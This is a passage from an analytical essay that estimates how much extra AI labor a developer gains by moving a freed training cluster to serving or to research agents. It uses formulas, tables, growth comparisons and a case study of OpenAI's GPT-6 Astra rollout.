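| OpenAI, 2025: 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| OpenAI, 2025, with Microsoft's chips added to serving: 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, 2024: 2.5 to 2.8 | about 2 | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026: 2.7 | 2 | 3.7 |

These inputs are estimates from different years. The 38% comes from 2024 spending, the even split from 2025 spending, and the number of chips from December 2025. GPT-4.5's run probably occupied between a quarter and two thirds of the research chips, which would put J between 1.25 and 1.7 with an even split. Uncertainty about OpenAI's total number of chips doesn't affect J, because a different total would change I and F by the same proportion.

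Less favorable values of r and c reduce the jump quickly. If OpenAI released half the cluster and those chips served models 90% as well as the fleet's, J would be 1.17.

A larger k can push J below 1. If the new model needs twice as much computing per task, J drops from 1.4 to 0.7, and the developer can finish 30% less work than before, even with the extra cluster. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old model on the fleet and running the new one only on the freed chips, which gives J = 1 + 0.38 ÷ 2, or about 1.2. A developer whose new model needs much more computing per task therefore has a good reason not to give it to everyone.

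### Compare it with ordinary growth

AI developers add chips all the time, so a jump of 40% matters less than it would in an industry with a stable stock of equipment. For a fleet that grows g-fold a year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of J is:

days = 365 × ln J ÷ ln g

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so g was about 4.5. At that rate, a fleet grows by 40% in under three months and doubles in under six. Freeing the training cluster would give OpenAI the serving capacity it could otherwise expect about 80 days later. If k were 2, the fleet would need about 90 days of growth to get back to where it started.

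OpenAI's serving chips probably grew faster than its total number of chips in 2025. If they increased from 100,000 to 870,000, they grew 40% about every eight weeks. If growth slows to threefold a year, a 40% increase takes about three and a half months. In 2024, when the serving fleet was smaller and OpenAI's total grew 3.7-fold, freeing the chips used for a final training run would have added as many serving chips as more than six months of growth.

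Ordinary growth in computing capacity can be sudden too. A new data center may add tens of thousands of chips within weeks. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, it gained access to 276,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. A sharp rise in a developer's capacity is therefore weak evidence that it has freed a training cluster.

The comparison can also count the same chips twice. When a developer permanently moves an aging training cluster to serving, those chips become part of the fleet's measured growth. Adding the cluster to a growth rate that already includes such moves overstates how fast the fleet will grow.

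The developer may also return a freed cluster to training. If the cluster serves users for two months and then starts the next run, the developer has to replace 334,000 chips or cut back its AI workforce. At 4.5-fold growth, the fleet would have added only about 240,000 chips in those two months.

### The jump inside the lab

For the developer's own research, I should be the number of chips already running agents for researchers. OpenAI hasn't published that number. Assume that it is 5% of the research chips, or 43,500 H100-equivalents. If the whole freed cluster runs more agents:

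J = (43,500 + 334,000) ÷ 43,500 ≈ 8.7

The answer is very sensitive to the assumed 5%:

| Research chips already running agents | J, if the final run held 38% of research chips | J, if it held 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 21 |
| 2% | 20 | 11 |
| 5% | 8.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 3 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 2 |

The 5% figure may be about right for 2026. The previous section's rough estimate of the agents' use was $2.2 billion a year at customer prices, or about 9% of OpenAI's research computing if research gets half of the $50 billion budget. OpenAI pays less than its customers do, and if running the agents costs half the customer price, the share is a little over 4%. But that estimate depends on guesses about the average researcher's use and the number of researchers, so anything from 2% to 10% seems believable.

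A lab could therefore get a much larger jump than its customers. It still might not notice a sharp break, because its use of agents was already growing fast. If that use grew at the same pace as the median OpenAI researcher's did between March and August 2026, it would increase 8.7-fold in about 80 days. The customer fleet happens to take about as long to grow 40%. The lab's growth can't stay that fast for long, because agents that start with a 5% share of research chips would occupy all of them after a 20-fold increase, unless the lab bought more chips or the agents needed less computing power.

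The lab's J is also a count of agents, not a measure of research progress. Under the formula that gives labor an exponent of 0.55, 8.7 times as much labor would make software progress 3.3 times as fast, but only if the additional agents were as useful as the existing ones.

### New weights on old chips

A developer can replace the old model with a new one on chips that are already serving users. It stops sending new requests to a group of chips, lets them finish their current requests, loads the new model's weights and starts sending requests again. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, so loading it at one gigabyte per second takes about eight minutes. By updating one group after another, a developer could switch a large fleet to the new model within days without interrupting service.

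A larger serving fleet makes the jump in numbers smaller but lets the jump in quality reach more chips. Suppose two developers each free 334,000 chips. The first already has 100,000 chips serving users, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and the second has 870,000. J is 4.3 for the first and 1.4 for the second. But if both replace their old models everywhere, the first has 434,000 chips running the new model and the second has 1.2 million, which gives the second almost three times as much of the new kind of labor.

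*GATE* distinguishes between two ways AI can take over more work: more digital workers become available for tasks AI can already do (the intensive margin), or AI becomes able to do a larger share of all tasks (the extensive margin). J measures only the intensive margin. If the old model couldn't do a job at all, the labor available before the release was zero, so J is undefined and one has to count workers instead.

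At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run about 13 million workers. Most of those chips already had customers. If OpenAI moved a tenth of them to the new job, it would start with 1.3 million workers, and the freed cluster could add 5 million more, which would be most of the labor. If OpenAI moved the whole fleet, the cluster would supply only 28%. The cluster therefore matters most for new jobs when the developer is reluctant to take chips from existing customers. The same is true inside a lab, where the chips running agents are also a small part of the total.

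These numbers fall if the new model needs more computing per task, but they don't necessarily become small. If it needs 100 times as much, as in Ord's example, J would be about 0.014 for jobs that both models can do, so replacing the old model everywhere would be a terrible idea. But the fleet and the cluster together could run 180,000 workers in a job that no AI could do the week before.

### Why labor rarely starts from zero

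Models usually get better at a job in stages. An old model might finish 20% of the tasks and a new one 60%. If both use the same amount of computing per attempt, and someone can tell which attempts succeeded, the new model needs a third as much computing per finished task, so k is a third and J is 3 even without any freed chips. A developer would miss this improvement if it counted every attempt as work, and would overstate it if it treated the old model as useless.

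Frequent releases divide the change into smaller steps. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes four rounds of releases in 11 weeks: GPT-6 Astra in September, then GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and, on November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Customers who waited until November saw one large improvement instead of the several modest ones seen by those who adopted each version.

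Developers also use early checkpoints of a model before they release it. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers had this kind of labor before the public got it in September, and the amount could grow as the model improved and they gave it more chips.

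Staged rollouts also spread out the public's share of the jump. A developer may give a model to a few organizations first, then to customers on expensive plans, then to everyone else. Safety testing can delay each step. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add tests after deciding that the model's hacking abilities might reach a critical level. Mass use can therefore start weeks after training ends, even if the chips are ready.

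### GPT-6 Astra as a check

Astra should have been a good opportunity for a deployment overhang, because OpenAI had just finished its largest training run, at a single site, and customers badly wanted the model.

The cluster was still small compared with OpenAI's whole fleet. Astra's run used roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's conversion for 100,000 GB200s. OpenAI's computing power was growing three- to fourfold a year in 2026, and by September it would have reached 3.6 million to 4.4 million H100-equivalents. If half of that served users, adding Astra's entire cluster would have given a J of 1.11 to 1.14, equal to four to six weeks of ordinary growth. If the cluster had run research agents instead, and 5% of the research chips were already running agents, J would have been 3.3 to 3.8. OpenAI said the run used more than 100,000 chips, so the cluster estimate and the figures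 based on it may be somewhat low.

The new model was also expensive to run. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, the everyday model that followed it. A model's price isn't its running cost, and a better model may need fewer tokens. But if k was close to 5, replacing the everyday model with the new one across the fleet would have cut the work OpenAI could do by more than three quarters, even with the training cluster added.

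OpenAI released Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organizations on September 3, and began extending it to paying customers the next day. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that Plus subscribers could use Astra for long jobs and programming, while GPT-5.6 Sol remained their best option in ordinary chats. Customers on the $100 plan could send Astra 50 chat messages a week, and those on the $200 plan 200. A spokesperson cited limited computing capacity and described Astra as a very large model. The hacking risk was another reason for staging access, so we can't attribute the whole delay to chips.

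Even this limited rollout strained OpenAI's capacity. On September 11, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while it added capacity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, had earlier told users not to worry because the company had compute, but he then admitted underestimating demand (鲍, *需求过大，OpenAI宣布暂停200美元Pro 20X新增订阅，已订用户不受影响*). The pause didn't affect existing subscribers, other plans or the API (the service that lets developers build on OpenAI's models).

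According to *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026), Astra also had no European Union data zone, so European businesses that had to keep their data there couldn't use it.

OpenAI may have kept the training cluster on research, or it may have moved the chips to serving and still not had enough. The evidence fits both explanations. According to the unofficial dates in *GPT 6*, reinforcement learning resumed on August 28, six days before the release, which suggests that at least part of the cluster was still training. Either way, customers didn't see a sudden surplus of AI labor when Astra arrived.

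Making the model more efficient probably mattered more than freeing chips. Within a week of the release, OpenAI said improvements for less common uses could cut the allowance those uses consumed to as little as a quarter to a third of its previous level, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *GPT-6 Astra需求空前，OpenAI称必要时会暂停Pro新增订阅* (2026). Users still complained that Astra used more of their allowance than Sol did for the same task. Allowance is a rough measure of computing because OpenAI decides how much allowance a given amount of computing uses.

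A larger improvement came in November. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the original by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and cost less than a third as much to run. If computing fell as much as cost, k was below a third, and the same chips could do more than three times as much of this work. But some of the saving came from price cuts of 20% for most tokens and 60% for input the chips had already processed. If OpenAI made both cuts by accepting lower margins, k could have been as high as 0.8. Keverenge also reports that early testers found the new models getting stuck in loops and stopping before finishing. Both problems waste computing, so the gain on real work may have been smaller than the gain on the test.

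The new weights spread quickly this time. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that they reached ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API at the same time. Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI began bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to that tab about a week later. Sol outscored the original Astra on one test at about a seventh of the cost, so much of the original Astra's quality could reach ordinary users through a cheaper model 11 weeks after Astra's release.

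Some old models stay in use even when a developer replaces them quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots, which let API customers keep a specific version of a model so that its behavior doesn't change. A developer that offers snapshots has to reserve some chips for old models until customers agree to switch.

### Mistakes that inflate or hide the jump

Most bad estimates leave out one of the quantities in the formula or take its value from the wrong source. The numbers below are based on OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025.

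| Mistake | Effect on the estimate | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the new AI workers with a lab's staff or a country's population | Inflates it, by ignoring AI labor already at work | There is no figure for the existing fleet |
| Dividing by last year's fleet | Inflates J from 1.4 to 4.3 | The cluster and the fleet have different dates |
| Treating all research chips as the final run | Inflates J from 1.4 to 2 | "Training" and "research" share one figure |
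| Using the old model's running costs | Inflates J from 0.7 to 1.4 if k is really 2 | Tokens or prices per task come from an earlier model |
| Comparing a fully loaded cluster with actual traffic | Inflates it whenever the fleet has spare capacity | One figure comes from chip speeds and the other from use |
| Crediting the cluster with the new model's abilities | Inflates the cluster's part | The supposed effect remains when F is zero |
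| Averaging over a year | Hides it: 38% more capacity for 30 days becomes 3% | The source gives only annual totals |
| Using the customer fleet as the baseline for a lab's own research | Hides it: 1.4 instead of 8.7 | The baseline includes chips that researchers' agents don't use |
| Treating a J near 1 as no change | Hides jobs that AI has just become able to do | There is no breakdown by job |
| Starting the clock at the public release | Hides labor the developer has already used | There is no date for the first internal use |

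These mistakes can compound. Someone who assumes all 870,000 research chips are freed and compares them with the 100,000 serving chips of a year earlier gets a 9.7-fold jump instead of a 1.4-fold one.
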